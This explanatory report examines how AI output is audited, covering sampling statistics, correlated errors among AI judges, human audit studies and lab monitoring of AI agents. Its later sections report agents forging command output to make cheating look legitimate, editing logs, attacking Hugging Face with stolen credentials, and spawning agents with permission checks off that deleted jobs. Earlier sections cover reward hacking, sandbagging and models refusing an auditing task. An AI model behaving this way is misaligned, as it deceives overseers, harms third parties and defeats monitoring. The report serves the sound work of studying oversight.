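Researchers have tested AI judges most directly on the logs of AI agents, which can be far too long for people to read. METR (2025) published a collection of these logs in which people had labelled cases of misbehaviour, including *reward hacking* (cheating to get a better score) and *sandbagging* (hiding how capable the agent is). METR's best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad logs at a threshold where they wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones.

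Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest model caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every model recognised one blatant case, in which an agent had rewritten its grading function so that it would always pass. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task. Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet good enough when it is important to catch nearly every case.

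Suppose 1% of 100,000 logs contain sandbagging. An auditor with these error rates would flag 800 of the 1,000 bad logs and 4,950 harmless ones, so people would have to read 5,750 logs and would still miss 200 bad ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the bad logs but also flag more harmless ones.

The first half holds mainly for common misbehaviour. As with human reviewers, correcting for false alarms works badly when the misbehaviour is rare. In this example, getting the false-alarm rate wrong by one percentage point shifts the estimate by 1.3 points, which is more than the 1% being measured. For rare misbehaviour, people would also have to read a random sample of the logs, and the saving would be small for the same reason as with serious errors in the summaries.

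Real misbehaviour may also be harder to detect than the examples. METR warned that its collection contains few natural cases and that they lack diversity. Much of the sandbagging came from models instructed to sabotage a task. Sandbagging often leaves no trace in the output, so monitors needed to see an agent's reasoning to detect it well. An organisation that buys its AI from a supplier may not have access to that reasoning.

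### Errors that models share

An AI judge is most likely to miss errors that it would have made itself. Hall and Thompson report that METR relied on AI agents to read transcripts in a large investigation and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically took the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. A more accurate AI judge may therefore share more errors with the best models whose work it checks.

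The same study used some models as judges, which graded other models against their own answers. The judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. They also underrated models better than themselves.

Asking several judges to vote helps less than their number suggests, because judges whose errors are correlated are worth fewer independent ones. The formula is the same as for summaries that resemble each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine judges, which makes them worth only 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items (5.1%), while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than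 one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten, which made it worth about 3.5 independent judges, but the errors of the most accurate judges were more strongly correlated. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two AI systems, one seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built specifically to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing difficult cases from one kind of judge to the other gained little. The cause was unclear. The judges may have had similar training or may all have applied the grading instructions too literally, and the human raters disagreed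 among themselves on some items.

Shared errors do little damage to the invented organisation's two-stage estimate, because experts review a random sample that includes summaries the judge has passed. They do much more harm when the judge decides what experts see. If the organisation had the AI rewrite every flagged summary until the judge passed it, the judge would find no errors in the final batch, and the remaining errors would be exactly those it can't recognise. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples before relying on a vote. For case summaries, experts would have to label that set, which would need to include errors that the judges had missed.

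## What random audits do to the behaviour of those audited

Random reviews measure existing errors and can prevent others, because people take more care when they know an expert may check any item.

### When carelessness stops paying

Economists call this situation an *inspection game*. Someone gains g by skipping work on an item. An inspector audits the item with probability a, the audit reveals the skipped work with probability d, and the penalty is then F. Carelessness does not pay when

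a × d × F > g.

Suppose a vendor supplies the 50,000 case summaries and has agreed to have a person check each one against the transcript before delivery. A check costs $20, so the vendor saves $20 by skipping it. The organisation audits 5% of the summaries, an audit reveals a skipped check half the time, and the penalty for each one revealed is $1,000. The vendor can expect to lose 0.05 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $25 for each skipped check, $5 more than it saves.

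If an audit revealed only one skipped check in 100, the expected penalty would be $10 even if the organisation audited every summary. Detection could be that low, because a skipped check often leaves no trace unless the summary contains an error. In the invented batch, 4.1% of summaries do. If experts notice 80% of those errors, d is about 3.3%. The organisation would then have to audit more than 61% of the summaries, at a cost of about $1.8 million a month, to make the $1,000 penalty effective.

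Penalties on the whole batch work much better against a vendor that skips checks routinely. Suppose the vendor's checks catch 80% of errors, and skipping them all saves $1 million a month but raises the error rate from 0.8% to 4.1%. If the experts notice every error, the plan of 134 reviews, which allows at most 3 errors, rejects the unchecked batch about 80% of the time and the checked one about 3% of the time. Skipping the checks doesn't pay if a rejection costs the vendor more than about $1.3 million, and the reviews cost only $8,040. Batch penalties don't work for a single caseworker who signs off 40 summaries a month, because even a careless one would pass only one or two errors.

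Once audits have made everyone careful, they find little and can look like a waste of money. A manager may then be tempted to cut them, which would make carelessness worthwhile again. The organisation therefore needs to commit to an audit rate in advance.

### A test on village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the threat of an audit in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Such projects normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 of the villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and present their findings at a public meeting.

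To measure how much money went missing, engineers who worked separately from the auditors dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what each road had cost. Olken compared these estimates with what the villages said they had spent. Some sand and rock is lost even in honest construction, so Olken also built four short test roads to measure that loss.

Missing spending averaged 27.7% in the ordinary villages and 19.2% in those expecting an audit. The difference for the roads alone was only borderline significant, but the evidence was stronger when Olken included culverts, retaining walls and similar works. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did not differ significantly from those still waiting for a visit, which suggests that the threat of an audit, rather than the visit, reduced missing spending.

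Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, probably because detection and penalties were weak. The auditors found a fault in 90% of villages, but most faults were procedural, such as missing receipts, and hardly any could have supported a prosecution. A village head who was exposed could still lose an election. Olken estimated that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the head faced re-election within two years.

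Each audit cost about $335 and reduced missing spending by about $468. Olken suggested that auditing 25% or 50% of projects might achieve most of the benefit for less money, but the experiment tested only audit rates of 4% and 100%.

People may also change the behaviour that auditors don't check. The Indonesian auditors did not examine who was hired to build the roads, and in audited villages relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get that paid work. Olken considered this a possible substitute for theft, though the relatives may simply have been reliable workers. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, students identified euro coins as a job. Monitoring improved their accuracy only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, and it made them less punctual whatever the penalty. It had no effect on theft.

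Audits may weaken other checks too. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's experiment, which had also encouraged some villagers to oversee the spending. That encouragement reduced missing spending substantially in villages without an audit, but not in villages with one. Caseworkers might report fewer bad summaries if they assume the auditors will find them.

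### Auditors who work for the audited

An audit deters little if the auditor can profit from a favourable report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the paper's estimate of what the required measurements cost. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did.

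Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

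Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest. Factories had good reason to take an honest report seriously, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the study.

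The experiment tested the four changes only as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeating the measurements would do little, for example, if factories could still choose auditors known to be lenient.

### What carries over to AI vendors and staff

An AI vendor that commissions its own quality report is much like a Gujarat factory that hires its own pollution auditor. The customer should choose the auditors and pay them a fee that does not depend on the result and covers the time a full review takes. It should also have a second expert repeat a random share of the audits, including those that found nothing wrong.

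Linking experts' pay to agreement with a second expert is riskier because two honest experts may disagree about whether a summary leaves out something important, whereas engineers can measure smoke again with the same instruments. Experts paid this way might start guessing what a colleague would say instead of giving their own view.

Penalties for individual staff have a similar problem. The Indonesian officials presumably knew when they were overstating costs and could stop. A caseworker who reads a summary carefully can still miss an omission, as many reviewers do, and no penalty will prevent that. If caseworkers face a severe penalty for passing a faulty summary and none for rejecting a sound one, they may reject anything doubtful.

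Penalising skipped work is fairer than penalising missed errors. The organisation could require caseworkers to note which lines of the transcript support the main facts in each summary, and have auditors check those notes. This would make a skipped check easier to detect even when the summary is correct. The notes would not show whether a caseworker had looked for facts missing from the summary, so auditors would also have to check for missing facts.

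### What an audit does to a model

An audit can threaten a vendor's income or an employee's job, but a model has neither. Mentioning an audit in the model's instructions might change what it writes, as any instruction might. The audit itself affects the model only if someone acts on the findings, for example by withdrawing the model, rewriting its instructions or training it further.

Training a model on the experts' verdicts reinforces whatever the experts approve. If they catch most wrong dates but few omissions, further training should reduce the wrong dates but may leave omissions as common as before. A low detection rate therefore limits how much an audit can change a model's behaviour, as it does with people.

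In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021) described conditions under which continued training could keep the total harm small. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period is important. Developers can then train the model on cases that arise in practice, without anticipating every difficult one. When the cases change, the model may do badly until further training corrects it, but it does little damage in the meantime.

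Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, compared with the best alternative. Let k be the number of decisions the model makes before its training can take account of a given one, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

If the model makes 100 times as many decisions, this limit becomes only ten times as large, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth.

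Random review suits this approach because it gives an unbiased sample of the model's decisions. But if experts review only 1% of decisions, the model gets little feedback and will probably take longer to improve.

Christiano's limit is useful only if ρ × k, the most damage the model can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. The hypothetical AI writes 50,000 summaries a month, or about 1,670 a day, and its ρ × k depends heavily on the kind of error.

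| Most harm from one summary | Most harm before monthly retraining | Most harm before daily retraining |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $2.5 million | $83,500 |
| $20,000 | $1 billion | $33 million |
| $50 million | $2.5 trillion | $84 billion |

These figures are worst cases, in which every summary causes as much harm as possible. The condition is plausible for minor errors, especially with daily retraining, but doubtful for serious ones. It fails for disastrous errors, because a single summary can cause $50 million of harm before anyone learns from it.

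An organisation can lower ρ by making decisions reversible, for instance with a waiting period and an appeal before a refusal takes effect. It can also keep the most dangerous cases away from the AI. Lowering k is harder for an organisation that buys its model, since it may have to wait for the supplier's next version.

Christiano assumed low stakes to separate the problem of giving a model good feedback from the problem of preventing catastrophes, so that researchers could work on the first. He did not claim that real uses of AI are low-stakes. The mathematical guarantee applies only to *convex* training problems, in which gradual improvement cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Neural networks don't have this property, though Christiano expected something similar to hold for them.

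The argument also assumes that developers can score each decision correctly, but its consequences may take years to appear. Even if every decision is low-stakes, the harm can add up. Christiano warned that things could get worse in a thousand small steps, none of which people understand. Summaries that consistently leave out one kind of evidence could harm many applicants, and further training would not help if the experts never noticed the omission.

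### Auditing whether people understand AI work

Audits can also test the people who accept AI work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed such audits for AI laboratories, where models now write most of the new code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student.

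The meeting would last up to about 90 minutes, and the staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They would get too little notice to study work they had never understood. At least one of them would have to answer adequately about each important aspect of the work. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

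Bodkin and colleagues also examined changes to open-source AI projects for signs that people are reading code less closely. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per line on changes with detectable AI use than they had on changes in early 2024, and 54% fewer on changes without detectable AI use. Fewer comments don't prove that people understand less, which is one reason to question them directly.

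If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. If auditors recognised only half of the failures, a failure rate of 25% would require 35 audits instead of 17. Even if all 17 audited contributions passed, auditors could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 16% of all contributions would fail.

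The consequences would depend on the result:

- After a *conditional pass*, a manager has to correct the gaps by a deadline, and the auditors check the correction.
- After a *failure*, the laboratory pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the staff understand it.
- After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the responsible unit loses its permission to release anything. The laboratory also has to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards.
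- If the meeting does not take place in time, the restrictions for a failure apply until it does.

Staff could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would normally stay in force during the appeal. A failure would not lead to disciplinary action or count against anyone in a performance review. The penalty would fall on the laboratory's release schedule, which would give managers a reason to allow staff enough time to understand the work.

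An auditor could apply the same idea to case summaries by asking a caseworker to explain why a summary they signed off was adequate. The answer might expose a careless check even when the summary contained no error. In the vendor example, where errors revealed only 3.3% of skipped checks, such questions could raise detection considerably.

Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. They propose a three-month pilot with two auditors and at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one contribution in ten would fail. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time (roughly 45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of staff time.

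The pilot would show whether auditors agree on their grades and how much the audits cost. If it found no gaps, though, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective. It would also impose no binding restrictions on development or release, so it could not test whether the threat of a pause makes people more careful.

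## How AI output is sampled in practice

Comprehension audits are still only a proposal, but AI laboratories already check the work of their own agents. A second AI model, called a *monitor*, reads transcripts of the agents' actions and flags suspicious ones, and people then read some of the flagged transcripts. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that this review happens after the agents have acted. The laboratory therefore has no closed batch to accept or reject, and can only discover harm and stop it from continuing.

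### How much people read

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the companies' own statements to estimate how much AI output people read. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every 1,000, and people read about 50. That implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts, of which people read at most one in a million. At OpenAI, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding runs go to a human reviewer.

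The arithmetic for Anthropic is correct, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, also gives the figure of 50. But the calculation covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and it combines numbers from two company documents that may not describe exactly the same traffic or period. The result is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

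The 50 transcripts reviewed each week are those left after a monitor and further automatic filters have removed everything else, so they are not a random sample. This is a bigger problem than the small share of transcripts reviewed. Fifty randomly chosen transcripts a week would add up to 2,600 a year, and if all of them were clean, Anthropic could report with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.12% of its transcripts contained a problem.

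Some of the agents' work never reaches a monitor either. The blog lists the share of each kind of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors read. If they read a random sample, we can calculate how many bad items it would take for a monitor to have a 95% chance of reading at least one.

| Internal traffic | Share monitored | Bad items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning output from common agent software | 100% | 1 |
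| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other extended reasoning output that involves tools | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Everything else | About 0.02% | About 15,000 |

For the two kinds of reasoning output, the monitor receives only what the model wrote, not the instructions it was following. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so coverage may now be better than these rates suggest.

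### What flagged transcripts can't show

As with Farahat's job postings, checking only flagged items doesn't show what the model missed. Anthropic's reviewers would receive the same 50 transcripts whether the monitor had overlooked five problems or 50,000. For the same reason, OpenAI's low escalation rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor doesn't recognise bad behaviour.

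Randomly sampling the unflagged transcripts would help only with common problems. If the monitor misses a kind of misbehaviour that occurs in one run in 100, a random sample of 299 unflagged transcripts has a 95% chance of exposing it. But even if the sample is clean, there could be 500,000 to a million bad transcripts a week among the 50 to 100 million. If ten times as many transcripts were reviewed and all were clean, that figure would fall to between 50,000 and 100,000, which could still be as many as the monitor flags.

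Anthropic could learn more by sampling the roughly 99,950 flagged transcripts a week that people don't read, which are far fewer and more likely to contain problems. If 299 chosen at random were all harmless, the filters would be discarding fewer than about 1,000 real problems a week. That limit would not cover problems the monitor never flagged.

Lawyers face a similar problem when software sorts through a company's files for documents to hand over in a lawsuit. They often draw a random sample from the documents the software discarded and have people check it for relevant ones. They call the relevant share of the sample the *elusion rate*, which can be low even when the software has missed many of the relevant documents. Suppose the software selects 2,000 relevant documents and discards 198,000, and reviewers find 10 relevant ones in a random sample of 1,000 from the discarded pile. The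 elusion rate is only 1%, but 1% of the discarded pile is 1,980 documents, so the software has missed about half of everything relevant. With a sample of this size, the software could have found anywhere from about 36% to 68% of the relevant documents.

A laboratory that reports a low rate of problems among unflagged transcripts should multiply that rate by the number of unflagged transcripts to estimate how many problems the monitor missed, then compare the estimate with the number it caught.

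### Testing the whole chain

Random sampling reveals little about rare misbehaviour, so laboratories also plant known cases. They construct transcripts of harmful actions a misaligned model might take and count how many the monitor flags. GovAI finds that the results published so far don't let outsiders judge the whole system. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the planted transcripts, but not how many of the flagged transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person.

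The difference could be large. Suppose the monitor reads a quarter of the traffic, flags 90% of the attacks it reads, and the filters pass on half of those. If the people who read them recognise 80% as attacks, the chance of catching any one attack is

0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 9%,

although the laboratory could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of planted attacks.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that if employees notice only blatant misbehaviour, a monitor can flag everything they flag and still miss everything subtle. Comparisons of two expert readers have the same weakness.

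Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole chain by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, anywhere in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US clinical laboratories must already pass a similar test. Alongside real patients' samples, they process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to them, and they face sanctions if they do badly. Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of this kind for people who review AI agents. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. As with planted summaries, even a good test would probably overstate how often real flaws are caught.

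Detection also has to be fast. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but another two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run. A sudden surge of 5,000 flags would take almost two years to review at 50 transcripts a week, though a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

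### Work that no sample could reach

A random sample supports conclusions only about items that had some chance of selection. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletion because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this, and a higher sampling rate elsewhere would not have provided one.

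A much larger gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Filters meant to block dangerous biological requests did not run on the traffic of about 50,000 outside contractors, who exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers. The setting that turned off the filters also prevented any record of what they would have flagged.

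Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. How reassuring this is depends almost entirely on how many dangerous transcripts the model would have missed. Reading a random sample could hardly settle this, because even 3,000 clean exchanges would be consistent with up to about 133,000 bad ones overall.

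Anthropic argues that getting serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated contact over weeks, not a handful of exchanges. If so, examining each contractor's whole history makes more sense than examining single exchanges. A model that recognised only 10% of dangerous exchanges would have a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one of 50 from the same person, provided its misses were independent. They might not be, since someone who disguises one request well will probably disguise the next. Randomly sampling contractors would not replace this search. There are as many contractors as summaries in the invented batch, so a sample of 299 would have the same 0.6% chance of including a single dangerous one.

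### An investigation too large to read

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to message each other. About 1,200 did so, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

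Semafor compares the length of the transcripts to that of 10,000 typical novels. At seven hours a novel, one person would need about 35 years of full-time work to read them. An average transcript would take about 54 hours, so three people working 12 hours a day for six days could have read about four, too few for even a small random sample of complete transcripts.

The investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. This was roughly $300 per transcript, compared with about $6,500 for a human reader at $120 an hour. The investigators found it hard to check the results by hand because messages and pieces of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. The agents also wrote more than 1,000 pages of reports, which were often difficult to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR had to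 take much of the agents' work on trust, even though it describes them as often unreliable.

Among the known errors, one analyst overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. An early search for deception missed that the agents had forged the output of their own commands. A later search for such tampering led to 96 transcripts with forged output but missed a forgery by the agent that had started the main message board.

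One case illustrates the analysts' tendency, which Hall and Thompson mentioned, to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, made too much of it, because the other agents had approved the plan. Errors of this kind all favor the agents, so they don't cancel out when the analysts read more transcripts. A better check would be to draw, say, 60 of the analysts' claims at random and have a person check each one against the transcripts. If all 60 held up, no more than about 5% of the claims would be wrong.

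### Where METR's random draws worked

Random sampling did show that the collection of transcripts in the investigation was incomplete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 messages at random from the message board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. Only three of the 15 came from agents in the collection. A more thorough search by OpenAI raised this to six.

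With only 15 messages, the true share could have been anywhere from 16% to 68% on OpenAI's count. OpenAI then drew 2,000 random messages, found about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. The margin of error was about 5 percentage points either way, which was small enough to show that most of the attackers' activity was missing.

OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler, broader search, some of which METR already had. METR drew another 100 messages and linked 99 of them to agents in the enlarged collection. It concluded that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. With one unlinked message in 100, the upper bound on the missing share is about 4.7% at 95% confidence, which supports "over 95%" but makes "well over" a slight overstatement. An AI analyst did the tracing, so a few of the matches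 could be wrong.

Random sampling suited this question unusually well because a message is short, whether a given agent wrote it is a matter of fact, and the fault in the first collection was common enough that a few messages revealed it. METR couldn't have used 100 random messages to rule out a single act of serious deception.

### When agents expect a check

The incident also shows how a model may respond to the prospect of an audit. To pass the test, each agent had to retrieve a secret code by breaking into a program in a prescribed way. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the codes without breaking in. They could have submitted these codes for full marks, because OpenAI's scoring did not check how the codes were obtained. But the agents had read the paper describing the test and wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that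 cheated.

Expecting a check discouraged agents from cheating in the obvious way, but many then spent days looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate. They developed a method that made the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contain output forged this way. All the forgeries METR found were small and easy to recognise, though it could not rule out more convincing ones.

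An audit of AI agents therefore needs a record that the agents can't alter. In this incident, agents edited some activity logs they could reach, but the transcripts came from a separate logging system and weren't affected. A random sample of records that the agents had rewritten would have been worthless, however large.

METR's independence was limited too. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, supplied the transcripts and the AI analysts, and could remove confidential information from the report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. The Gujarat pollution auditors had a more direct conflict of interest, because the factories they inspected paid their fees.

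### Thirty papers at each stage

Researchers have begun to hand whole literature reviews over to AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents combine the results of experiments on how well people and AI work together. The agents screened 15,495 records by title and abstract and kept 2,403. They then looked for the full text of each, included 420 papers, and extracted 1,955 results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

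Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each of the three stages (screening, full review and extraction). They call this a sanity check and do not report how many errors they found. Even if they had chosen the papers at random and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate at each stage would be 9.5%, or about 40 of the 420 papers at the extraction stage.

The same bound is much weaker at the screening stage, where many records are rejected. A random sample of 30 screening decisions would include about 25 rejections. Even if all 25 were correct, up to 11% of the 13,092 rejected records, or almost 1,500, could have been wrongly rejected. Of the records that passed screening, 17% ended up in the analysis. At that rate, 1,500 wrongly rejected records would include about 260 missing papers, compared with the 420 that the agents found. To show that fewer than about 42 papers were missing,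 a tenth of the number included, someone would have to check about 160 rejected records and find no errors. That would probably take one person a day or two, since the records are only titles and abstracts.

An AI auditor from another company's model family also checked 30 randomly chosen papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full reviews, and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes among the extracted results. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the disagreements over full reviews to papers that the auditor couldn't open. Under the auditing rule for missing documents, those five papers would count as errors unless someone could check them another way, which would make the error rate at that stage 17% instead of zero. The extraction result is more encouraging, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different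 companies also share mistakes.

Errors at these rates would matter more for some conclusions than for others. The finding that AI helps people rests on 1,955 results, and a few wrong numbers would hardly change it. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed 49 of the 451 experiments because their results were unusual, the average benefit fell only from 0.53 to 0.45 standard deviations. The finding that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone rests on 171 results from 54 experiments. Removing eight unusual experiments reduced that shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. It remained statistically significant, but its size depends on a few experiments, so a person should check those first and in full.

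The analysis also updates automatically as new papers appear, so a single check of 30 becomes less informative with every update. Dodge's plan for continuous production would suit it well, with full checking resuming after a change of model as well as after an error. If the agents added 20 papers a month, checking all of them would be manageable, which is seldom true of AI output.
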